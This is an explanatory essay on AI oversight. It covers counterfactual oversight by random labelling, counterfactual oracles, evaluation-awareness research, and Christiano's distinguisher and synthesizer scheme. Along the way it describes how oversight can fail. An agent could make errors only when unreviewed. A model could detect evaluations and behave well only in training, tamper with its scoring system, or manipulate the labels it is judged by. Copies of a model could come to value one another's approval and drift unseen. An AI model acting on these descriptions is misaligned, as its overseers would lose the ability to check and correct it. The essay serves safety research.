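Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies what might motivate future AI systems that learn like brains, would not use amplification. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he predicts that AI systems built by amplification would be too weak to add much to the danger from superintelligent AI or to help much in solving it. At most they would be part of the background, like internet search engines.

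Much of Byrnes's case concerns learning. Spending weeks on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics changes a person's brain, but a model trained to imitate her normally does not change while it works. Byrnes predicts that a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra could not make progress in the subject even if it were given textbooks. Nobody has run this experiment. Some readers replied that a model might overcome the limit by writing useful notes for its later steps. A commenter on the 2026 post also doubted that systems built by amplification must stay weak, because GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had probably solved an open research problem in mathematics. This evidence is indirect because it concerns one language model's abilities, not what amplification adds.

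Byrnes takes two problems from Demski that apply to approval-directed agents however they are trained: the stand-in for the human can diverge from the real human, and the judge is limited by what she knows. To illustrate the second, Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", an invented phrase that would mean nothing to its supervisor. A supervisor outside the agent can at least wait for results. But if the agent uses a model of her to evaluate each plan as it reasons, her ignorance can lead it to drop the idea before anyone tests it.

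This is the opposite of what Christiano hoped to gain from approving small steps. He expected many simple judgements to add up to more than the overseer could manage alone, while Byrnes expects the judge to fail as soon as an unfamiliar idea appears. They disagree about whether an agent can always reach a new idea by steps that the judge understands. One commenter thought it might, and suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human could follow well enough to repeat the experiments. If the AI built a new concept from other concepts, it should be able to use them to explain it, and a concept that it can't explain may be nonsense.

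Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that the basic design can work. His example is Alex, the man described earlier, who judges his plans by imagining how his honest friend Hugh would react. If Alex tricked Hugh into thinking him honest, Hugh would praise him later, but the Hugh he imagines is appalled as soon as Alex considers the plan. Byrnes attributes Alex's pride in his honesty to "Approval Reward", an innate part of the brain's reward system whose existence he hypothesises. The imagined Hugh evaluates the plan before it can affect the real Hugh, as in Demski's solution to the hard problem of wireheading.

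The analogy shows that this kind of motivation is compatible with human-level intelligence, but not that it is reliable. Byrnes notes that other considerations can outweigh it, so Alex may deceive Hugh anyway. Alex is also guided by his beliefs about what Hugh values, and those beliefs may be wrong. Byrnes answers "I don't know!" when asked what the comparison implies for building safe AI, or whether it solves either of Demski's problems. He also tells a commenter that he has no plan for aligning advanced AI.

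Another commenter asked whether people have the same cap on ability. The commenter suggested that brilliant people such as the mathematician Terence Tao may choose mathematics partly because others can check their work, while philosophy and long-term strategy are much harder to judge. If so, humans don't prove that the cap can be overcome. Byrnes replied that his point was narrower. A physicist might try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate string theory. The imagined judge influences the physicist's conduct but not his physics. An AI built that way could have ideas far beyond its overseer, but a separate part of it would have to decide which ideas were good, and that part might well be goal-directed.

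Some commenters doubted that human honesty would carry over to machines. Alex may be honest partly because Hugh would turn against him if he discovered a trick, and limited intelligence may make people safer than their motives alone would. Byrnes replied to the first point that some people stay true to their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. The second point is harder to dismiss because a developer could copy a safe but limited AI and remove the limit. Another commenter suggested that people seek the approval of the whole group they identify with. Many copies of an AI working together might come to value one another's approval instead of ours, and their values could then drift without any human noticing.

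## Labelling a random sample of decisions

People could notice that kind of drift only by continuing to check what the agents do. Developers often do most of their checking while they train the model, which then has to apply the labels from training to whatever situations come up later.

### When a situation could hardly have come up in training

As mentioned at the start, a model trained in advance is in effect told to do what the overseer would have approved of if the situation had appeared in training. For an agent that works with ratings, this conditional means picking the action *a* with the highest

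E[*R*(*o*, *a*) | *o* appeared in training]

For an observation that could hardly have appeared, the answer depends on how it might have got there.

Suppose a negotiating assistant, of a kind that appeared after the manager labelled her cases, offers to swap three meetings and asks for a reply within four seconds. If this message had been among her cases, it would probably have been a phishing drill, or perhaps a hypothetical case that a colleague had made up. The table gives invented ratings for both possibilities.

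| Reply | If it were a drill (70%) | If it were a hypothetical case (30%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the swap | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.275 |
| Report the message as an attack | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.725 |

The assistant reports a genuine offer as an attack. A better model of the manager wouldn't help, because the forecast may be perfectly accurate about a past in which the message was almost certainly not a genuine offer. Christiano found the definition unsatisfying for this reason. He wrote on Arbital that the imagined event may be extremely improbable.

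Mathematical guarantees for learned models have the same gap. Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* distinguishes two kinds. Under a batch guarantee, a predictor trained on enough examples does almost as well on new examples from the same distribution as the best fixed predictor in some comparison class. Christiano thought this guarantee was more or less impossible to use rigorously in practice, because data that arrives after training normally comes from a different distribution. An online guarantee limits the predictor's total shortfall on any sequence of cases, but it requires continuing feedback.

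### Choosing the cases afterwards

Christiano's way of supplying that feedback is counterfactual oversight, which he also called putting a human in the counterfactual loop. It works like this:

1. The agent receives an observation, predicts what the overseer would say if asked, and acts on the prediction.
2. A random draw decides whether this decision will get a label. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggested a chance of perhaps 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
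3. If the draw selects the decision, the overseer studies the circumstances, for hours if necessary, and gives her answer.
4. The learning algorithm adds her answer to the training data and updates the model.

The system can also make the draw before the agent acts, as in Christiano's original description, provided that the agent can't tell the result.

With a random draw, the agent predicts what the overseer would say if this decision were selected. The draw is as likely to select a strange observation as an ordinary one, so being selected is no evidence about where an observation came from. If the draw picks the four-second offer, the manager judges a real offer from a real company, and the agent's prediction no longer depends on what the manager would say about a drill or a hypothetical case.

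She can also judge each decision carefully, because she judges so few. Christiano imagined one person overseeing a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. He argued against lowering the rate to zero, because the reviewer would get out of practice and the model needs some evidence of how she judges. A capable model might need little evidence, just as someone who has heard her ask people to be careful with certain boxes can predict that she'd object to a plan that drops them.

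In some cases, developers could test whether predicted oversight is better than actual oversight. They would record the circumstances of a decision and compare how well the model and a person who has to decide on the spot predict the result of long deliberation.

The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) summarises a $50,000 grant to Christiano for work on the idea. In it, he named two challenges. An agent could do harm by mispredicting the operator, and the operator might have to judge matters too complex to reason about unaided. Random sampling helps mainly with wrong predictions.

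### Why the sample is representative

Let ℓ(*o*, *a*) be the size of the agent's error on a decision, and let *S* be 1 if the draw selects the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the draw selects each decision with probability *r*, independently of *o* and *a*. Then

E[ℓ | *S* = 1] = E[ℓ*S*] / P(*S* = 1) = *r*E[ℓ] / *r* = E[ℓ]

The same calculation with 1 − *S* gives E[ℓ | *S* = 0] = E[ℓ], so the expected error is equal on labelled and unlabelled decisions, however much the world has changed since the agent started work. Christiano concluded in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that a learner which behaves well on the training data must also behave well on the test data.

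The sample is reliable only if the choice of decisions to review is independent of the agent's errors. If the manager reviewed only decisions made in office hours, an agent could make no errors by day and get 5% of its decisions wrong at night, and she would find no errors. Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographic random number generator to choose the decisions. He expected simpler methods to be good enough in most cases, but wanted to know that an almost perfectly robust method existed for extreme cases.

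Training has to make the error small, because the equation doesn't. After a sudden change, the error may be large for a while on both kinds of decision. Because the overseer's own answers define ℓ, a mistake that she would also make doesn't count as an error.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the assistant makes one million decisions. The overseer labels a random 0.1% of them, about 1,000, and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in 1,000 decisions is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So at 95% confidence she can only rule out error rates above about 0.3%, and the million decisions could still include about 3,000 serious errors. If she finds no serious errors in *n* labelled decisions, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is reasonably large.

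| Share of decisions labelled | Labels | Overseer's time at ten minutes each | Serious errors she can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | Under 2 hours | About 260,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 hours | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,667 hours | About 300 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 16,667 hours | About 30 |

Christiano's rate of 0.001% makes sense only for a very large group of similar systems that share labels, or for a model that people have other reasons to trust. The limits also apply only to the million decisions already made, so next month's decisions need their own sample.

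An agent can have a low average error and still fail on every decision that matters. Suppose 20 of the million decisions are critical, and the agent gets all 20 wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 0.002%, and a random sample of 0.1% of the decisions has only about a 2% chance of including any of the 20. Christiano described how a predictor with a good online guarantee could behave this way. It would predict trivial details better than any human could, then make wrong predictions about important decisions while still meeting the guarantee.

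He thought this very unnatural behaviour for a predictor. He proposed requiring it to do as well as simple modifications of itself, such as a person who consults it but relies on her own judgement for important decisions, though he called this approach unsatisfying. A simpler measure is to label critical decisions at a much higher rate, since the equation above then holds separately for critical and routine decisions. This requires someone to recognise a critical decision before knowing how it turns out.

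### Errors that nobody can undo

The label comes after the action. If the assistant words an invitation badly, the manager's correction improves the next one. But if it wires the company's savings to a fraudster, the correction comes too late to prevent the loss, even if that decision is in the sample.

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano set out when it is enough to keep retraining on new data. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total value of what happens, *k* the delay before the agent learns from a decision, counted in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. His target is to lose no more than about

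ρ*k*√*T*

compared with a model that does what people want. If ρ is $100 and *k* is 10, a million decisions may lose about $1 million, or $1 each, ignoring a constant factor. A hundred million decisions may lose about 10 cents each. But if one decision could do $10 billion of damage, the same formula would allow an average loss of $100 million per decision over the first million, which is no protection at all.

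Christiano's argument for reaching the target assumes a perfect measure of each decision's value, and he acknowledged that the standard proof doesn't cover neural networks. The argument also assumes feedback on every decision, so an agent that gets labels for one decision in a thousand would learn more slowly.

Low-stakes decisions can also be dangerous. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the steps.

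*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has the same limit. It outlines an argument that an AI trained through debate would be safe to deploy, partly because continued training would keep its error rate steady during deployment. The paper acknowledges that this fails when a few bad actions could be unacceptable, because an AI might then behave well only in training. One suggestion is to apply similar techniques to candidate actions before the AI carries them out. This could catch an irreversible error in time, but if a person has to judge the actions, it also brings back the delay that random sampling avoids.

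### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arrived at a similar arrangement while working on a different problem. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, but its answers can still affect the world. If investors trust an oracle that forecasts a company's collapse, they may sell their shares and cause it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle that has no reason to exploit this effect.

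With some small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which the paper calls an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the true value *F* and scores the answer *x*, for example by −(*F* − *x*)². If people do read the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. Its best answer is therefore

*x* = E[*F* | erasure]

the value it expects if nobody sees the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with a causal diagram. The state of the actual world, where people read the answer, doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

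Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecasts. If a forecast was published, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

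An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts could have reached zero error by forecasting 10.5 for that company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would have been right only because publishing it raised the profit. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to steer people, but its answers are somewhat less accurate about the world in which people act on them.

Wei Dai explained the link to Christiano's idea in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An erasure means that the episode was randomly selected for training. Counterfactual oversight applies the same method to predicting a human.

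Dai's version also requires the oracle's output to stay isolated until the label exists, so that it can't influence the label. An agent that acts in the world can't fully meet this condition, because designers can hide its recommendation from the overseer but not the effects of what it has already done. For example, a misleading report may reach the manager before she labels the decision to send it. Random selection makes the sample representative, but it doesn't stop the agent's actions from influencing the labels.

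Even isolation may not be enough. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that a physical system computes the score, so a capable oracle might tamper with that system. Dai had written that this couldn't happen if the scoring system was secure, but later said he had changed his mind. Another reader pointed out that if several groups ran separate oracles, the others' forecasts would still be public when one group hid its own, and the oracles could learn manipulative predictions from one another.

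Dai also worried that an oracle might come to believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will change its labels. A very low labelling rate makes this worse. Suppose an agent believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in a simulation where hostile operators label every decision, while the real overseer labels one in 100,000. If the agent assumes that this decision will get a label, the chance that the label will come from the operators is 0.000001/(0.000001 + 0.00001), or about 9%. At a labelling rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 0.1%.

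### Predicting a hundred consultations in a row

Christiano claimed that if a system is safe when it consults a person at every step, a version that predicts most of her answers will fail catastrophically only if a prediction is inaccurate or the original would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted this "so long as nothing goes wrong". A person consulted at every step remembers the first 99 questions when she answers the hundredth. If the system predicts those 99 answers and the hundredth question is randomly selected for her to answer, she hasn't seen the earlier questions and may answer differently.

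Small omissions can also add up. Suppose that in each round there is a 1% chance that the manager would stop everything and ask to see the whole plan. Over 100 rounds, there is a 63% chance that she would do so at least once. A model that always predicts her most likely answer would be right in 99% of rounds but would never stop. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that by round 100 she would be very likely to stop the process, so a model that failed to do so would be making an obvious error. But he thought a system with a patchy understanding of her might still make that error, or that the results might get gradually worse over a million rounds, with no final round in which the problem would be caught. An imitation learner that samples its answers would do better because it would stop about as often as she does.

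Christiano also made the stronger claim that if the person behaves sensibly and the original system is safe, a catastrophe requires a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong. Yudkowsky asked by whose standard the prediction would seem wrong. He imagined ten barrels that the human can look into and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls and the human says "red" each time, so the AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The human finds this prediction absurd, but it was a reasonable inference from the AI's data. Yudkowsky took such cases as a reason to keep real people involved.

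Christiano again relied on his claim that even a rough model of people rules out the worst mistakes, though he set aside the case in which the AI thinks it is in a simulation. Yudkowsky thought they mostly agreed on the weaker claim and differed mainly over how accurate the predictions would be.

Random labelling helps with part of this disagreement. The labelled decisions come from the agent's own run, so the overseer sees situations the agent's earlier predictions helped create. But she sees them one at a time, and if the agent always leaves out a remark that she makes in 1% of rounds, its decision looks correct almost every time. She could find the omission by reviewing a random sample of whole projects, each of which would take 100 labels.

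*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a guarantee for an entire run in a world that never resets. Its imitator asks for help in much the same way as the cautious one described earlier, so it also needs someone available to answer. The paper's main result limits the probability of an event when the imitator acts, provided the event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout. Going a hundred rounds without a review could be such an event, if the manager would almost never let it happen.

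### Keeping the overseer available and up to date

Counterfactual oversight also needs a person who can judge the agent's actions for as long as it operates. The manager may retire, or other companies' assistants may start to negotiate in ways she can't follow. In the second case, she would still be labelling a representative sample of decisions, but her judgements would be poor.

The manager also has to label often enough to keep up with change. Suppose the office assistant makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them start to involve a new kind of negotiating assistant. If she labels 0.1% of all decisions, she labels ten a day but sees one of the new decisions only every ten days. If the model needs 20 such labels to learn what she wants, collecting them will take 200 days, during which the office assistant will make 20,000 of the new decisions. Labelling 10% would shorten this to two days,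 but she would have to label 1,000 decisions a day. This makes it attractive to produce artificial examples of new situations in advance.

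## Telling new data from training data, and producing it in advance

With artificial examples, the manager could label 20 of the new negotiations in one morning instead of waiting 200 days for them to appear in her sample. In *Synthesizing training data*, on Arbital, Christiano works towards such a scheme in stages. He assumes a steady supply of tasks whose nature changes over time, and developers who will keep paying for training. For simplicity, he also assumes that the agent trains each morning and makes its real decisions later in the day.

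### Training each morning on earlier days

The first stage needs only an actor, a learner that makes decisions by predicting which action the overseer would recommend. On the morning of day *N*, the actor trains on labelled observations from earlier days, all tagged "day *N*". New observations that arrive during the day get the same tag, so the actor predicts what the overseer would have recommended if the observation had come from an earlier day and she had labelled it that morning. After the morning's training, the actor can work without her. But the developers lose the guarantee that random labelling provided, because the labelled observations are no longer a random sample of the agent's decisions.

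Observations with matching tags may still differ in other details. In Christiano's example, an observation carries the tag "29 November", but the actor can tell from the position of the sun that it is 30 November. The clue can be very slight, since the noon sun in the northern hemisphere is only about a sixth of a degree lower on 30 November than on the day before. Yet every training observation with that tag came from 28 November or earlier, so the actor has to predict an answer from the 29th about something that happened on the 30th.

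Suppose the observation is a message from a supplier who asks whether "yesterday's order" still stands. The manager placed an order on the afternoon of the 29th, after cancelling one she had placed on the 27th. Christiano lists four things the actor might do, but the replies are invented.

| What the actor might do | Reply to the supplier |
|---|---|
| Predict what she will say on 1 December | Confirm the order |
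| Predict what she would have said on 29 November about a message from the next day | None: report the message as suspicious, because she has not placed the order yet |
| Treat the message as though it had arrived before 29 November | Say that the order is cancelled |
| Conclude that it has misread the sky | Perhaps none until someone has checked the date |

The training data doesn't determine which of these the actor will do, because no observation in it conflicted with its tag. Christiano wrote that he wasn't sure what the actor should do.

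He used the date because it is a simple feature that always differs between old and new data. He worried more about the changes that machine learning brings, which also build up from day to day. On 30 November, people work with slightly more sophisticated systems than they did on the 29th. The difference is most noticeable in the mornings, when one AI system helps people train another, and it would grow as such systems took on a larger role.

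### Measuring how unfamiliar an observation is

The second stage adds a distinguisher, a learner that estimates whether an observation is training data or test data. It learns from both kinds of data from all previous days, tagged as they were at the time. Today's test data can become tomorrow's training data, so developers have to make sure the distinguisher sees each observation only once. Otherwise it might memorise particular messages instead of learning how new data differ from old.

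The developers also weight the two kinds equally. By Bayes' rule, the ideal output is then

*D*(*o*) = *p*_test(*o*) / (*p*_test(*o*) + *p*_train(*o*))

where *p*_test(*o*) and *p*_train(*o*) are the probabilities of the observation *o* among test data and training data. Christiano suggests that the system should stop and notify the user when *D* is above about 99%, which means that

*p*_test(*o*) > 99 × *p*_train(*o*)

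The next table applies this rule to the office assistant, with invented frequencies.

| Observation | Share of test data | Share of training data | *D* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invitation | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% | The actor decides |
| Offer from another company's assistant | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 95.2% | The actor decides |
| Such an offer with a four-second deadline | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | The system stops |
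| Calendar showing today's date | 1 in 2 | None | 100% | The system stops |

Without equal weighting, a distinguisher that learned from 50 times as much test data as training data would give even the routine invitation a 98% chance of being test data. Anything about twice as common in test data as in training data would then stop the system.

The threshold also limits how badly the actor can do. An observation that passes is at most 99 times as likely among test data as among training data, so

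P(an observation passes and the actor errs | test) ≤ 99 × P(the actor errs | training)

If the actor makes serious errors on one in a million training observations, it makes them on at most 99 in a million test observations that pass. This guarantee is much weaker than the one from random labelling, and it holds only if the distinguisher is ideal.

### Why the distinguisher must be as perceptive as the actor

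If the actor detects the sun and the distinguisher doesn't, the observation passes and the actor may do any of the four things in the table. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a related formal argument that safety tests reveal little about a model that relies on a feature that is rare in the tests but common in real use. If the feature appears in one in 100,000 tests and one in 100 real decisions, 1,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of including it. A distinguisher could catch the difference only if it can detect the feature.

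This is why Christiano delays the actor's training by a day, so that on day *N* the actor uses training data only up to the morning of day *N* − 1. The distinguisher can learn only from completed days, because on the morning of day *N* there is no test data from that day yet. An actor trained on that morning's data would have more recent information than the distinguisher.

Another option is to combine the two learners by letting the actor refuse to answer. Its rewards should make refusing worthwhile only when it is at least 99% sure that an observation is test data. For example, a refusal could earn 1 point on test data and lose 99 on training data. If the actor assigns probability *p* to test data, the expected value of refusing is *p* − 99(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.99.

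Experiments on language models give some idea of how perceptive an actor might be. They usually measure how well a model can tell an evaluation, in which someone is checking its behaviour, from real use. Researchers often call these evaluations "tests", but "test data" in Christiano's scheme means real use. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random evaluation as more evaluation-like than a random sample of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

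In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell evaluations from real use in 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents carrying out tasks. Scores also depend on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's score by up to 0.08, so a distinguisher might be more accurate than its score indicates.

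A model can get these scores without often being 99% sure. If the ratings for the two kinds of transcript followed bell curves of equal width, a detector scoring 0.89 would be that sure about only 4% of the real transcripts, and one scoring 0.95 would be that sure about 21% of them. The system would stop far more often if its observations contained something decisive, such as a calendar.

A model's answers are a poor guide to what it can detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activations of six open models. A linear probe could separate prompts in an honesty benchmark from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. But when the models answered 1,000 of the benchmark's prompts three times each, a judge model found no sign that they suspected an evaluation in at least 93.9% of the answers.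 The probe's rating of a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being evaluated.

Developers nevertheless use such remarks as a measure of realism. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with real use by how often the Beam model mentions being evaluated. The rates were similar except on jailbreak evaluations, which try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Similar rates are weak evidence that the model can't tell evaluations from real use, since it may notice a difference without mentioning it.

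The distinguisher would also have to improve along with the actor. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that their internal distinction between evaluations and real use became stronger with size, following a power law.

### What narrow training leaves out

The language models in these studies had learned from a huge variety of text. A learner with narrower training may lose the information it needs to recognise an unfamiliar input. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove this for an idealised form of supervised learning. If all the training images show colon tissue, the features that identify them as colon tissue don't help to tell one class from another. A learner that keeps only what it needs will therefore discard them. In the paper's notation,

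*I*(*x*_d; *z*) = 0

where *x*_d stands for the features that identify the domain, *z* is the learner's internal representation, and *I* measures how much one reveals about the other.

The researchers tested image classifiers on 11 narrow datasets, including satellite photographs, rocks and playing cards. They trained each classifier on two thirds of a dataset's classes, then tried to detect images from the remaining classes and from other domains, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. For the colon-tissue classifier, a common method based on the classifier's confidence had to reject 53% of familiar images, on average, to catch 95% of the images from another domain. A detector built on a separate network with much broader training needed to reject almost none. The experiments didn't measure the lost information directly, but the gap is what one would expect from the theorem.

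An actor trained only on the manager's emails could similarly give a confident routine answer to something that isn't an office email. A distinguisher that relied on the actor's internal features would miss the problem too. Broad training would help with inputs this foreign, but a new kind of negotiation is more like a new class in a familiar domain. In tests with new classes of that kind, the broadly trained detector had to reject about 80% of familiar images to catch 95% of the new ones, averaged over ten of the datasets, and every other method had to reject at least about 60%.

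### Producing today's observations in the morning

A distinguisher that works well causes a different problem. Today's date has never appeared on a calendar in the training data, so the distinguisher rejects every observation that includes an up-to-date calendar. The office assistant sees six calendars at every step, so it could never act. Most of the manager's answers don't depend on the exact date, and Christiano thought it should be easy to transfer knowledge despite such a change. But he didn't consider the problem trivial, and he expected other versions of it to be much more harmful.

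His third stage adds a synthesizer, which learns to produce artificial observations meant to pass for future test data. On the morning of day *N*, it produces observations tagged "day *N*", and its reward for each is *D*, the distinguisher's probability that the observation is test data. These observations then join the training data for the actor and the distinguisher. If the distinguisher learns to recognise them, it will classify them as training data and the synthesizer's reward will fall, so the synthesizer has to make them realistic to keep earning a high reward.

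The synthesizer doesn't have to match the real frequencies closely to be useful. In the table, half of the test data included a calendar with today's date. If the synthesizer puts a convincing calendar in one of every 50 training observations, *D* falls from 100% to about 96%, and the actor can go ahead. Any share above one in 198 would be enough.

Artificial data also make the actor's question more sensible. Previously, the four-second offer could have appeared in the training data only as something like a phishing drill. Now it could also appear because the synthesizer anticipated it and the manager answered it as a genuine offer. This works only if the manager treats the artificial messages as though they were real.

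The contest between the two learners resembles a generative adversarial network, a method for producing realistic images. One neural network generates images, another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves by training against the other. The ideal classifier follows the same formula as the distinguisher, with photographs in place of test data and generated images in place of training data. If the generated images match the photographs perfectly, the classifier's output is always 50%. If the synthesizer worked this well, the actor's training data would match its test data, and Christiano thought the procedure would then be extremely effective.

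But the synthesizer has to imitate observations that nobody will see until later in the day, while image generators learn from photographs that already exist. The distinguisher has learned how each past day's test data differed from that day's training data, and the synthesizer has to predict what the same kind of difference will look like today. Image generators also tend to produce a few convincing kinds of image and neglect the rest, and a synthesizer with this fault might produce convincing calendars but no negotiations.

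Christiano suggested making the task easier by setting aside some earlier data as raw material. The synthesizer could take yesterday's emails and change only what was needed to make them look like today's. He called this stage his "last principled proposal". His next idea, hiding details that are too hard to produce in advance, was an ad hoc way to make the synthesizer's job easier.

### How realistic artificial data can be

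OpenAI has had considerable success with lightly modified real data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a model write a new one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as evaluations. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of conventional evaluations, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

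The same researchers ran an experiment similar to Christiano's contest. They took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had one model, the simulator, simulate the responses of the software tools. A second model, the detector, saw the start of a session followed by a real and a simulated continuation, and had to pick the real one. Over eight rounds, AI agents improved the simulator and the detector in turn by rewriting their instructions. The simulator did much better when it had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and a read-only network connection. With all of these, the detector mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, where chance would be 50%, compared with 11.6% without them.

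However, the simulator reconstructed past sessions, which is easier than predicting new ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model, or what they do after a new tool comes out. Using the most recent conversations may reduce the mismatch. Christiano's synthesizer would have an advantage here because it has to predict only one day ahead.

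Modified data can also keep traces of their origin. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations. The model family that had written the original still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how much a conversation seemed like an evaluation. A synthesizer that edits yesterday's emails might leave similar traces that the distinguisher could detect.

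Simulating a whole session from a description is harder. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the task and its surroundings, either of which can make a simulation recognisable. The researchers summarised real coding sessions at the UK AI Security Institute, then recreated the same tasks with a simulated user and simulated tools. Shown a real session and a recreated one, the best model picked out the recreated one 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance.

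Newer models were harder to fool in a later study. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) recreated 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. Even with the better of two techniques for improving realism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the recreated session more realistic than the original less than 20% of the time. The two studies used different simulators and sessions, so they don't show how quickly detection is improving.

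### Looking for the actor's mistakes in advance

The synthesizer could also help with adversarial training, the search for inputs that make a system fail. Machine learning researchers often give extra weight to difficult examples already in the training data, and Christiano's extension of the synthesizer would create new ones. The synthesizer could still earn a reward for producing observations that look like test data, and it could earn another for producing ones that might be test data and that the current actor would handle badly.

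Handling a case badly is hard to define. Some cases are too difficult for any current system, so training on them would be pointless. Christiano wanted cases in which training could improve the actor's answer. The overseer could say whether the actor looks capable of doing better, or developers could train it on a few similar cases and see whether it improves quickly. Judging which of two mistakes is worse or easier to fix is enough, without giving either a score.

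He also wanted the cases to be fairly realistic, or at least to score high when the importance of the mistake is multiplied by the probability of the situation. Suppose the office assistant has a one-in-100,000 chance of meeting a fraud that would cost the company $50,000, and a one-in-50 chance of writing a clumsy greeting that does $1 of harm. The expected losses are 50 cents and 2 cents per decision, so the fraud deserves more attention even though it is 2,000 times rarer. OpenAI's method of replaying conversations would probably miss even rarer cases, since OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

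Christiano thought that if the method worked very well, models would behave reasonably on all the data that people and machines can imagine, as well as on the data they have seen. The synthesizer wouldn't have to be much more intelligent than the actor, and people could help it search. But a danger that neither people nor the synthesizer can imagine would still be missing from the training data.

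The two conditions for the new reward also work against each other. Souly and colleagues made routine coding tasks look real, but models could still recognise scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and often remarked that these were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Ahlqvist and colleagues took 149 such scenarios, including many with other kinds of temptation, and tried to make them more realistic. The model running the scenario wrote several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under evaluation criticised them and chose the most convincing. Across four models, the share of comparisons in which a simulated conversation seemed more realistic than a real one rose from 1–14% to 6–26%. But the scenarios also drifted from what the researchers meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5.

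Even a perfect imitation of a rare danger can be recognised as training data if it appears too often. Suppose a certain fraud makes up one in a million test observations, but the synthesizer makes it one in 100 training observations. *D* is then only about 0.01%, and a good distinguisher will be almost certain that any example of the fraud is training data. Christiano didn't say how high *D* must be for an observation to count as possible test data. If the minimum is 1%, the fraud can be at most 99 times as common in training as in real use, or about one in 10,000 observations. A set of 2,000 labelled cases would then have only about an 18% chance of including it.

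## The censor: filtering observations until they could have come from training

The synthesizer can write tomorrow's date on a calendar, but no matter how good it gets, it can't produce every detail of tomorrow's observations. Christiano's example, on Arbital, is a message that the pope publishes every morning with the date and a digital signature. The signature is a number that the signer computes from the exact text and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can make a new one. Changing the date on yesterday's message makes its signature invalid. A distinguisher that can check signatures would recognise every genuine message as new, and the system would stop every morning.

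Ullman and Vadhan (2020) proved that a similar difficulty arises with artificial databases meant to resemble a real one without exposing anyone's record. They assumed, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm with a standard privacy guarantee can always produce a database that matches the real one on even simple statistics about pairs of columns. Their proof uses databases of digitally signed records. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Christiano's synthesizer, which may copy old messages freely, but both problems arise because checking a signature is much easier than forging one.

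Christiano's answer is a fourth learner, the censor, which hides the signature.

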